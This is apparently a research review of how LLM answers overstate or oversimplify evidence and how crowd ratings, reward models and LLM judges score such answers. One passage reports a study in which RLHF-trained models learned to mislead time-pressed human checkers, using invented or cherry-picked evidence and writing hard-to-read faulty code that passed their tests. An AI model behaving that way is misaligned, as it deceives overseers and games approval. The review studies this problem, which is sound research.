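In this study, asking for accuracy helped. Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content, and keep the original level of certainty together cut the share of news versions with altered certainty from 64% to 42%, averaged over five models. Adding the instruction about certainty brought strengthening and weakening roughly into balance. The models still made many errors in both directions, so the average certainty of their output would look fine even though individual claims were too strong or too weak.

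People found it hard to judge which of two versions sounded more certain, and their agreement was low (alpha of about 0.25). GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable substitute for one rater, though its ratings are not precise.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested long reports that models wrote after searching the web. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. Their method has five steps:

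1. Extract the report's main conclusions.
2. Have one language model search the cited documents for support for each conclusion, and another search for limits and counterevidence.
3. Identify the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance.
4. Sort the evidence by aspect, so that findings for and against the same point are side by side.
5. Have an LLM judge score the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5.

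The judge gave a score of 3 or more to 25% to 27% of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. These percentages may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of a sample of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Agreement between the two human annotators on whether a conclusion deserved at least a 3 had a kappa of 0.62.

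Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest, which may explain some of the smoothing. When researchers gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of its conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 25%. The documents alone reduced the share to 51%, and the instructions alone to 44%.

### What the writer left out

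Strength and scope describe what a text states, but A's most serious fault is what it omits. Researchers who study text simplification (rewriting a text in easier language) compare the new version with the original and mark what the writer inserted, changed or deleted. Deletions are the hardest to judge because leaving things out is the purpose of simplifying. A summary of a coffee study can drop the name of the statistical software without harm, but dropping the fact that coffee drinkers also smoked less would change what readers conclude. Annotators therefore need a rule for which deletions matter. Singha Roy and colleagues' judge sensibly asked whether the omission changes the main takeaway.

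Omissions seem harder to correct than false statements. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tested three models on 4,500 summaries of health records. Stricter instructions and retrieved explanations reduced its measure of unfaithful content by 26%, but its measure of omission only modestly. Omissions can also favor one side. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored selective reporting separately in summaries of clinical trials and found that models tended to present results in a favorable light. A single annotator scored only 51 pairs of summaries, so agreement between annotators is unknown.

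Some measures of exaggeration can't detect omissions. When Belem and colleagues extended their test to whole documents, they matched each claim in the original with its counterpart in the new version and compared the certainty of the two. A caveat that the model dropped entirely had no counterpart, so the test couldn't detect the omission.

### Connecting different views

Integrative complexity is a measure from political psychology that doesn't need a source text. Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock used it in the 1970s to compare what governments wrote during international crises that ended in war with what they wrote during crises that didn't. Coders give a passage a score from 1 to 7 based on differentiation, which means recognizing more than one view or dimension of an issue, and integration, which means explaining how those views or dimensions relate. A score of 1 means neither is present,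 3 means differentiation without integration, 5 means both, and 7 means that an overall principle organizes the connections. Even numbers are for passages in between.

A gets a 1, because it presents only one view and one conclusion. B gets about a 3, because it offers two explanations for the same finding but doesn't relate them. It could get a 5 by adding "Both could be true, and comparing people with similar health would show how much of the difference is due to coffee."

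Coders score the structure of the reasoning, not its accuracy, so a high score isn't always desirable. If somebody asks whether the Earth is round, "yes" gets a 1, and an answer that weighs the case for a flat Earth gets at least a 3.

### Why readability formulas don't help

Readability formulas look like a natural measure of simplicity, and a computer can calculate them instantly. The best known is Flesch reading ease:

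score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A has 11 words, 2 sentences and 13 syllables, so it scores 101. B scores 52. Changing "lowers" to "raises" in A reverses its meaning but leaves the score at 101. Changing "lowers" to "may lower" weakens the claim and increases the score to 102. The formula measures word and sentence length, which have no fixed relation to whether a claim is too strong or leaves something out.

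The two answers score as follows on all the schemes.

| Scheme | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim strength (0–3) | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | generalized: generic, present tense, action-guiding | generalized: generic, present tense |
| Important omissions | type of evidence, rival explanation | size of the effect |
| Integrative complexity (1–7) | 1 | 3 |
| Flesch reading ease | 101 | 52 |

Developers who want answers that are easy to read but not simplistic have to measure readability and oversimplification separately. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* does this for cancer research by reporting a Flesch score for each summary and checking the summary's facts against the source.

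### Fidelity and truth

Most of these measures compare a text with a source, so the result depends on the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had models answer clinical questions and support every claim with a quote from medical guidelines. The quotes fully supported only 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the figure rose to 85%. The guidelines supported most of the claims that had looked too strong, but the model had quoted too little of them.

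Different parts of one article can also differ in how strongly they state a result. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model read the main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. A summary that matches the abstract could therefore still exaggerate the article. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline but didn't assume it was right. They note that some articles are too cautious and many already exaggerate.

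Suppose an article reports that the smokers in its sample developed lung cancer more often, and a chatbot summarizes this as "Smoking causes lung cancer." The summary raises the claim strength from level 1 to level 3 and turns a past-tense finding about a sample into a generic. The stronger claim is also true, and many other studies support it. The chatbot should make that claim when asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, but give the weaker one when asked what the article found. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly concede that broad claims are an essential part of science when the evidence supports them, and that the public reasonably wants to know what results mean for people now. Their study measured fidelity to the original text and didn't assess whether the broader claims were warranted.

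People usually ask chatbots about the world rather than about a particular article, so an evaluation should compare the answer with all the relevant evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues come closer to this by comparing a report with every document it cites. But a report that cites only favorable studies could still get a good score.

### Easy texts and confident readers

Oversimplified answers are a bigger problem when readers can't tell that something is missing. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* describes an experiment by Lisa Scharrer, Yvonne Rupieper, Marc Stadtler and Rainer Bromme at the University of Münster. Participants trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to consult someone knowledgeable after reading science articles for a lay audience than after reading articles for experts. The Psychologist reports that they also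 agreed more with the claims in the easier articles. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. Scharrer's team thinks that technical language reminds readers how complex a topic is, while an easy text makes them feel they have understood it.

Articles for experts differ from popular ones in content as well as wording, so comparing the two can't show whether the easy language or the missing detail made readers confident. The distinction matters for chatbots because their answers should keep the plain language but include the caveats.

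A team at the University of Cologne found the same effect with video summaries of research. Viewers considered the simpler videos more credible and felt better able to evaluate the studies themselves. They also understood the content better, so some of their extra confidence may have been justified. To show that easy texts make people overconfident, researchers would need to check whether readers' confidence rises more than their accuracy.

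## What crowd preference rewards

Easy texts can make readers more confident, but that doesn't show that people prefer them. Researchers usually test for a preference by measuring a quality in answers that people have already rated, then checking whether answers with more of it got higher ratings. Real answers differ in several qualities at once, so some researchers have also changed one quality on purpose and compared the ratings.

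### Which errors cost an answer most

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used both methods. They started from ten errors that almost any answer should avoid, based partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which speakers should be truthful and relevant and give no more or less information than needed.

| Error | The answer |
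|---|---|
| Harmful | is unsafe or likely to offend |
| Fluency | has grammar or spelling mistakes |
| Scope | acts like a person or offers to do things a chatbot can't |
| Repetition | repeats itself |
| Refusal | turns down a reasonable request |
| Formatting | ignores the requested format or length |
| Relevance | goes off topic |
| Factuality | gets facts wrong |
| Inconsistency | misrepresents information in the request |
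| Contradiction | conflicts with itself |

One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts for these errors. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The researchers then used a lasso regression, which predicts the overall rating from the marked errors and sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how much a particular error lowers the rating.

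Six of the ten error types affected the ratings, and the other four were the rarest, so the ratings covered the list fairly well. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Training a model on these ratings would therefore penalize it more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly.

The error marks aren't independent of overall impressions either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although answering the wrong request doesn't make an answer false or self-contradictory. Crowd workers' scores for debate posts had a similar problem, because the scores for different qualities rose and fell together.

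### Confidence and missed errors

The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write in a particular style. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Others were to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

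| Style | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd found factual errors in cautious answers about three times as often as in authoritative ones, whereas the researchers found twice as many errors in the authoritative answers. The crowd found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of their rate in authoritative ones.

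The researchers checked only 300 answers for each error, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is perhaps eight answers. They also say their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The gap between the two groups of checkers is too large for either problem to explain. Cautious answers have a lower error rate partly because they are shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

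The simple-language row is the closest these data come to testing oversimplification. The researchers found somewhat more factual errors in simple answers than in complex ones, but the crowd's estimates hardly differed. With so few answers per style, this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that raters wouldn't notice what answer A ("Yes. Coffee lowers your risk, so drink three cups a day") gets wrong by oversimplifying.

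Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence than it seems because workers were asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive. A comparison between models is even weaker evidence. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

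### Hedges in votes and reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges and boosters (displays of certainty such as "I'm sure") in four preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). When one text in a pair had a hedge and the other had neither kind of marker, the hedged text won 9% less often. Raters therefore prefer plain statements and mildly dislike hedges, and they don't seem to reward boosters.

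The votes tilted only slightly against hedges, but the reward model trained on these collections penalized them heavily. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about the capitals of various countries and had it score openings such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between the plain and hedged averages means a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain opening. The openings contained no answer, however, so the penalty for a hedge in a complete answer may be smaller.

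A rater who knows nothing about the subject has some reason to prefer an unhedged answer. When the same researchers had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with boosters were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. But a policy can get the same reward by deleting the hedge and leaving the wrong answer in place, and readers won't take the missing hedge as a warning. In a trivia game about capital cities, participants relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with boosters. They would presumably take A's bare "yes" for confidence as well.

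Those votes and models date from 2023 or earlier. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the older one and four that are at or near the top of a standard ranking. They wrote each answer either directly or after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and proposed that a good reward model should rank the versions in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

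All five models got the last comparison backwards, preferring direct wrong answers to hedged ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes the score. The repair has three steps:

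1. Collect h for many hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge.
2. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that stands for hedging.
3. Before scoring any new answer, remove the part of h that lies along that direction: h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

At α = 1, the repair removes h's entire component along p. For example, if h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), h_new would be (0, 4), and the first number could no longer affect the score.

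The repair reduced every model's bias against hedged answers. Models still scored direct answers higher where they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but now scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The same method gave mixed results for stated confidence. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer, then measured how closely a model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it got the question right. A perfect correlation would be 1.

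| Reward model | Before | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal helped the two Qwen models but damaged the two Llama models, probably because it removed useful information about confidence along with the bias. A developer would have to tune α for each reward model.

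The proposed ranking also assumes that every question has a known right answer, so a hedge can only reflect the speaker's ignorance. For the coffee question, the evidence itself is uncertain. Answer B's "Probably a little" is therefore better than an unhedged "yes" even if the model knows the research perfectly, but a reward model that followed the ranking exactly might still penalize it.

### Citations that don't support the claim

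Citations are the easiest form of supporting detail to count. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and picked the better answer. To see what went with winning, the researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(difference in model strength + γ × difference in the feature)

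Each feature has its own estimated γ. If γ is 0, the feature makes no difference, and if it is 0.3, one extra unit of the feature (on a normalized scale) raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model read the cited web pages and labeled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no clear effect. In some of the irrelevant cases, the model that wrote the answer had made up a connection between the page and the claim. Users apparently noticed that an answer had citations but seldom checked them, so a policy trained on their preferences could get nearly as much reward for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

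Researchers voting on answers in their own fields behaved differently. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 such researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training.

| Feature | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
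| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The negative coefficient may not be due to expertise, because the two sites also differ in other ways. In SciArena, both chatbots worked from the same thirty passages of scientific papers, and the site removed bold text and bullet points. The questions were about research literature, and citations are much of what people asking such questions want. SciArena also counts irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the negative coefficient could partly reflect contradictions. In both projects, language models did the labeling, and the results are correlations.

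Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, taking account of which models and subjects were involved. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy:

diversity = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

where p_i is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. One that cites the same four papers twice each also has a diversity of 2, but it has eight citations.

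A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points when diversity was held constant. More diversity raised it by 1.8 points when the number of citations was held constant. Researchers seem to like a range of sources and find repeated citations tiresome. This could explain why the simple citation count in SciArena had a coefficient near zero, since the two opposite effects would mostly cancel out.

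In a second dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhDs, the effects had the same signs and were larger. These annotators also penalized mismatches between an answer's numbered citations and its reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. Hou and colleagues didn't examine whether a citation supports its claim, so their results neither confirm nor weaken the contrast between the two arenas.

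They also gave the comparisons to four LLM judges, which couldn't open the sources. Scrambling the words in an answer's cited titles, or replacing the publication years, made every judge 6 to 20 points less likely to choose it. Swapping the links so that each title led to the wrong page lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, although a reader who clicks would consider this the worst of the three faults.

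### Length, formatting and what people say they want

Users might vote for long answers with many citations because that is what they want. In the PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, crowd workers first rated the importance of qualities such as being factual or creative, then scored answers to their own prompts from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the importance ratings of 1,396 of these workers with the scores they gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models.

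For each of seven qualities, the researchers devised a text proxy, a simple measure that a computer can calculate. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length, lists and headings, and phrases typical of refusals. Among answers to the same prompt, length was the strongest predictor of the score, and a one-standard-deviation increase added 5.6 points. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusal language lowered the score by 2.1. The best proxy was similarity between the answer and the prompt, which added 3.7 points. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, even though participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

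The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores for the same prompt. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6%. Adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%.

The conclusion that people don't reward what they say they value depends on whether the proxies measure those values. Chen and colleagues could check this because participants had also rated their favorite answer in each conversation on the seven qualities.

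| Quality in the survey | Text proxy | Association with the perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written and coherent | few cut-off endings, repeated phrases or invented dialogue | 0.09 |
| Covers several viewpoints | phrases that introduce viewpoints | 0.08 |
| Factual and informative | numbers and capitalized words | 0.01 |
| Helpful and relevant | similarity to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Safe | phrases expressing caution | −0.01 |

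A perfect match would be close to 1, so even the best proxies did badly. Length, with an association of 0.09, was a better guide to whether an answer seemed factual and informative than the proxy designed for that purpose.

A scorer can be named after a construct but measure something else. The proxy for being factual gives both original coffee answers 0 because neither contains a numeral or a name. Adding the invented trial, with its "20,000 adults" and "30% fewer deaths", would raise answer A's score to about 6 per 100 words. Counting hedge words to measure caution is a similar shortcut. The PRISM analysis isn't evidence against careful annotation, because nobody carefully annotated these answers. It also compares the proxies with what people perceived, and people may have thought the long answers were more factual than they were.

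People who said they cared more than most about a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on it. When the researchers used proxies for the qualities instead of other participants' perceptions, the average link between stated priorities and scores was indistinguishable from zero.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length in their scores. Developers might therefore learn more by asking users how long an answer should be than by asking how much they value informativeness.

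The preference for longer answers also has limits. In Search Arena, it was about half as strong for simple factual questions as for questions overall, and Hosking and colleagues found that people liked longer answers only until they became repetitive. Fein and colleagues found the opposite bias in several of the newer reward models they tested. When they padded correct solutions to math problems from about 170 words to 480, these models more often chose a wrong but shorter solution. The models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

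### The case for crowd preference

Most of this evidence concerns what raters miss, but they also catch a lot. Their overall ratings reflected every common error on the list of ten, although no one had shown them the list. They also notice things that a list might leave out. When Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, one of the highest-ranked models in SciArena, they found that its strengths included fuller explanations of the cited papers and more exact terminology. The annotators who penalized mismatched reference lists also did so without needing a specific criterion.

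The person who asked a question also knows things about it that others don't. In Search Arena, three expert annotators reviewed 100 votes and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreements will be users' mistakes, but in others the user knew what the question was for and the experts had to guess. Users also tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of these answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the articles were too broad for the question or too old for one about recent events. A rubric that gave credit for citing an encyclopedia would have favored answers that users tended to reject.

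The crowd is also not the source of every bias in a reward model. Voters disliked hedges slightly, but the reward model trained on their votes penalized hedges heavily. Better training methods might fix part of the problem without a new theory of what makes an answer good.

### Ratings that express no preference

All of this assumes that a rating expresses a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and had answered only to be cooperative. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that language model training data contains them too, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine ratings.

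Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, where some people scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which the exchange was identical and the scores were at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, meaning opinions that people form on the spot based on what they happen to notice. The 57% applies only to cases chosen for being inconsistent, and most ratings in general were fairly stable.

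Some of the 44 may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants saw up to four answers side by side, so they could have given the same greeting a high score next to three poor replies and a low one next to three good ones. Their preferences would be real, but the scale would shift with the other answers shown. Having participants choose between two answers would avoid this problem.

Inconsistent raters can still bias the result. In a second dataset, of harm ratings for prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

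The researchers who voted in SciArena had much more reason to care about the answers than the people behind the scores for "Hi there!". When they voted again on some comparisons after at least two weeks, they agreed with their own earlier votes at a kappa of 0.91 and with a second expert at 0.76. The gap suggests that most disagreements between experts reflected real differences in preference, and that preferences can be stable when people care about the question and know the field.

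### Persuading raters who are short of time

Even a stable preference can favor a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people only three to ten minutes to check the work of a model trained on human feedback. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, and the researchers knew which answers were correct.

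Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The training rewarded approval, and arguing better for wrong answers was one way to get it, although nobody had intended to train a deceptive model.

In the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and subtly flawed causal reasoning. Many of those answers would have looked well supported to an annotator who marked claims and premises without reading the passage. In the programming task, some faulty programs passed every test the human checkers wrote, and the code had become harder to read.

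## Automatic scoring and agreement with experts

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts to compare pairs of long answers in their own fields. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. At that pace, it is impractical for experts to read the thousands of answers in a large evaluation, or the far larger number that a model writes during training. Developers therefore use programs to score answers, and they have to check how closely the programs' scores match those of careful readers.

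### Three kinds of scorer

| Scorer | Takes in | Returns | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature count | the answer, sometimes with a reference answer | a number, such as hedges per 100 words | the feature can change while the quality stays the same |
| Trained classifier | the answer, often with the question or sources | a label or score like those in its training data | texts unlike its training data, or labels that partly follow something else |
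| LLM judge | the answer, a definition of the quality and a scale | a score or a choice, with reasons on request | small changes to the prompt, and mistakes it repeats every time |

Feature counts are easy to compute and understand. ROUGE, a metric designed for summaries, counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference for the coffee question were answer A ("Yes. Coffee lowers your risk, so drink three cups a day"), the more careful answer B would get a low score because the two share few words.

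A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labeled. Xu and colleagues built one from 17,598 crowd comparisons of long answers, the way developers build a reward model. Such a classifier learns whatever the labels depend on, which often includes answer length.

An LLM judge needs no labeled examples, so researchers can switch it from scoring cogency to scoring hedging just by changing the definition. They still need human labels to check whether it applies the definition as people do.

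### LLM judges and the argument taxonomy

An early test, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* by Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now several generations old, score the Dagstuhl debate posts from 1 to 3 on all fifteen qualities in the taxonomy. PaLM 2's repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.40 among the three human experts. This comparison favors the model, because three runs of one model are more like one person answering three times than like three separate people. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, PaLM 2's alpha fell below 0.8.

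Agreement with people was lower and varied with the quality being scored. The researchers measured it only on posts where all the human raters in a group had given the same score. For the experts' overall quality scores, that was 134 of 304 posts. Even on these easier cases, the highest alpha was 0.71, for appropriateness and global relevance, just above Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Agreement was worst on local and global sufficiency, where GPT-3.5's scores differed systematically from the experts'. These are the qualities closest to supporting detail and dealing with objections, so they matter a lot for chatbot answers.

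Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using models as extra annotators, because adding five PaLM 2 scores to the experts' three raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding a single PaLM 2 score lowered it to 0.37. The rise as more were added probably comes mostly from the PaLM 2 scores agreeing with each other.

Choosing between two arguments is easier than placing one on a scale. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, therefore tested twelve downloadable models on 13,952 pairs of arguments from the Webis corpus, which crowd workers had compared on cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Their method has four steps:

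1. Show the model two arguments and the definition of one quality, and ask for "A", "B" or "Tie".
2. Ask three times and take the majority answer.
3. Fit a Bradley-Terry score to every argument, counting a tie as one win for each side.
4. Compare the resulting ranking with the ranking from people's choices.

The best results came from Llama-70B with three labeled examples in its prompt.

| Quality | Same choice as people: always answering "A" | Same choice as people: Llama-70B | Correlation of Llama's ranking with people's |
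|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 48.3% | 53.0% | 0.48 |
| Effectiveness | 45.6% | 52.8% | 0.49 |
| Reasonableness | 46.8% | 53.0% | 0.46 |

Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 for Llama and call this moderate agreement. But by their calculation, choosing at random gets 0.29 and always answering "A" gets 0.41 to 0.44. An ordinary kappa would be about 0 for both, so 0.49 overstates the agreement. If Llama chose A, B and ties about as often as people did, its ordinary kappa would be about 0.2.

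The rankings are more encouraging. Each argument takes part in about 22 comparisons, so some of the model's mistakes cancel out. Always answering "A" gives a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.15. Some failures are also easier to see in the rankings than in agreement on pairs, which can be high even when the ranking is poor. Olmo2-7B, a small model, tended to choose whichever argument came second. Its reported kappa reached 0.40, but its ranking correlated at −0.10 with people's. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how well a second person would have done.

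The three qualities were about equally hard for Llama, but this doesn't show that it can tell them apart. People's scores for these qualities overlap heavily, so a model that gave each argument the same general score three times could get similar results. Adding definitions of the subdimensions to the prompt, without labeled examples, didn't reliably help. The average ranking correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.47 for Llama but fell from 0.47 to 0.44 for Qwen2.5-72B. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* that language models mainly need systematic instruction in argumentation theory. They had training in mind, so adding definitions to a prompt is only a weak test of their idea.

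Llama and Qwen agreed with each other much more than with people. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.82, so adding a second model as a check would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar result in legal reasoning. Three LLM judges ranked the systems consistently, but their scores followed a shared pattern rather than the human annotators' judgments, and the paper warns against treating reliability as validity.

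### Scoring a new kind of text

*ArgBench* includes nine tests of argument quality among its 46 tasks. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, averaged an F1 of 0.48 on them when given a few examples. It scored 0.60 on finding and linking the parts of arguments, and 0.66 on recognizing their perspective. The tests have different numbers of labels, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but increasing model size also improved scores least on the quality tests. In one family, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Today's leading models are stronger than GPT-4.1, so these 2025 scores don't show the limit of what models can do.

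To test transfer, *ArgBench* trained eight models on every task except one and then tested them on the one left out. For scoring the Dagstuhl posts, this worked about as well as training on the posts themselves, with four models doing better and four doing worse. The best, DeepSeek-R1-32b, reached 0.56 when this training left out the Dagstuhl scores and 0.51 when it included them.

That is good evidence of transfer to a new dataset, but not to a new genre, because the other tasks included GAQCorpus, which uses the same taxonomy and also contains debate posts. Xu and colleagues tested their classifier on data that differed more from its training data. They trained it on crowd comparisons of answers written by people and by a web-searching model, then tested it on experts' choices between Reddit and GPT-3 answers. It matched the experts' choices 67% of the time, compared with 68% for always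 choosing the longer answer.

### What experts disagree about

The experts in that study made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers and wrote a paragraph to explain each choice. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. Chemistry, law and technology had only one expert each. Agreement was lower in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where two law graduates judged which of two legal arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from random guessing.

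Xu and colleagues then coded the qualities mentioned in 50 explanations by their experts and 50 by crowd workers from an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific details, which they could judge without knowing the subject. Both groups most often named ease of understanding as decisive. The two groups had read different answers, which may explain some of the differences.

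These qualities can conflict. A more complete answer is usually longer and harder to follow, and experts who agree about what an answer contains can still disagree about whether the extra material is worth reading. One question was why people go bald on top but not at the sides. A Reddit user wrote "Seems unsettled but here's a theory" and gave one explanation. GPT-3 gave two, one hormonal and one environmental, and the expert preferred its answer for covering both. Someone scoring the answers on hedging might have preferred the Reddit answer.

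Any two experts in the study by Xu and colleagues chose the same answer about 80% of the time, so Xu and colleagues go too far in concluding that an overall score for an answer isn't meaningful. They argue more convincingly that single qualities may be easier to score automatically. The table shows how often some of the methods they tested matched people's choices.

| Method | Experts' overall choice | Crowd workers' choice of the more factual answer |
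|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 46% |
| Classifier trained on crowd preference | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-3 trained on crowd preference | 69% | 58% |
| QAFactEval | not tested | 69% |

QAFactEval was built to check an answer against source documents, and it was the best method at that task. But a version of the classifier that was also given the documents reached 65%, a difference of only about six answers on 149 pairs. The result weakly supports what Xu and colleagues suggest.

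### Marking errors instead of choosing an answer

Experts can also mark what is wrong with each answer. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts in seven fields compare Reddit and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions and highlight five kinds of error:

- a false assumption in the question
- a factual mistake
- irrelevant material
- missing information
- an unhelpful example, analogy or link

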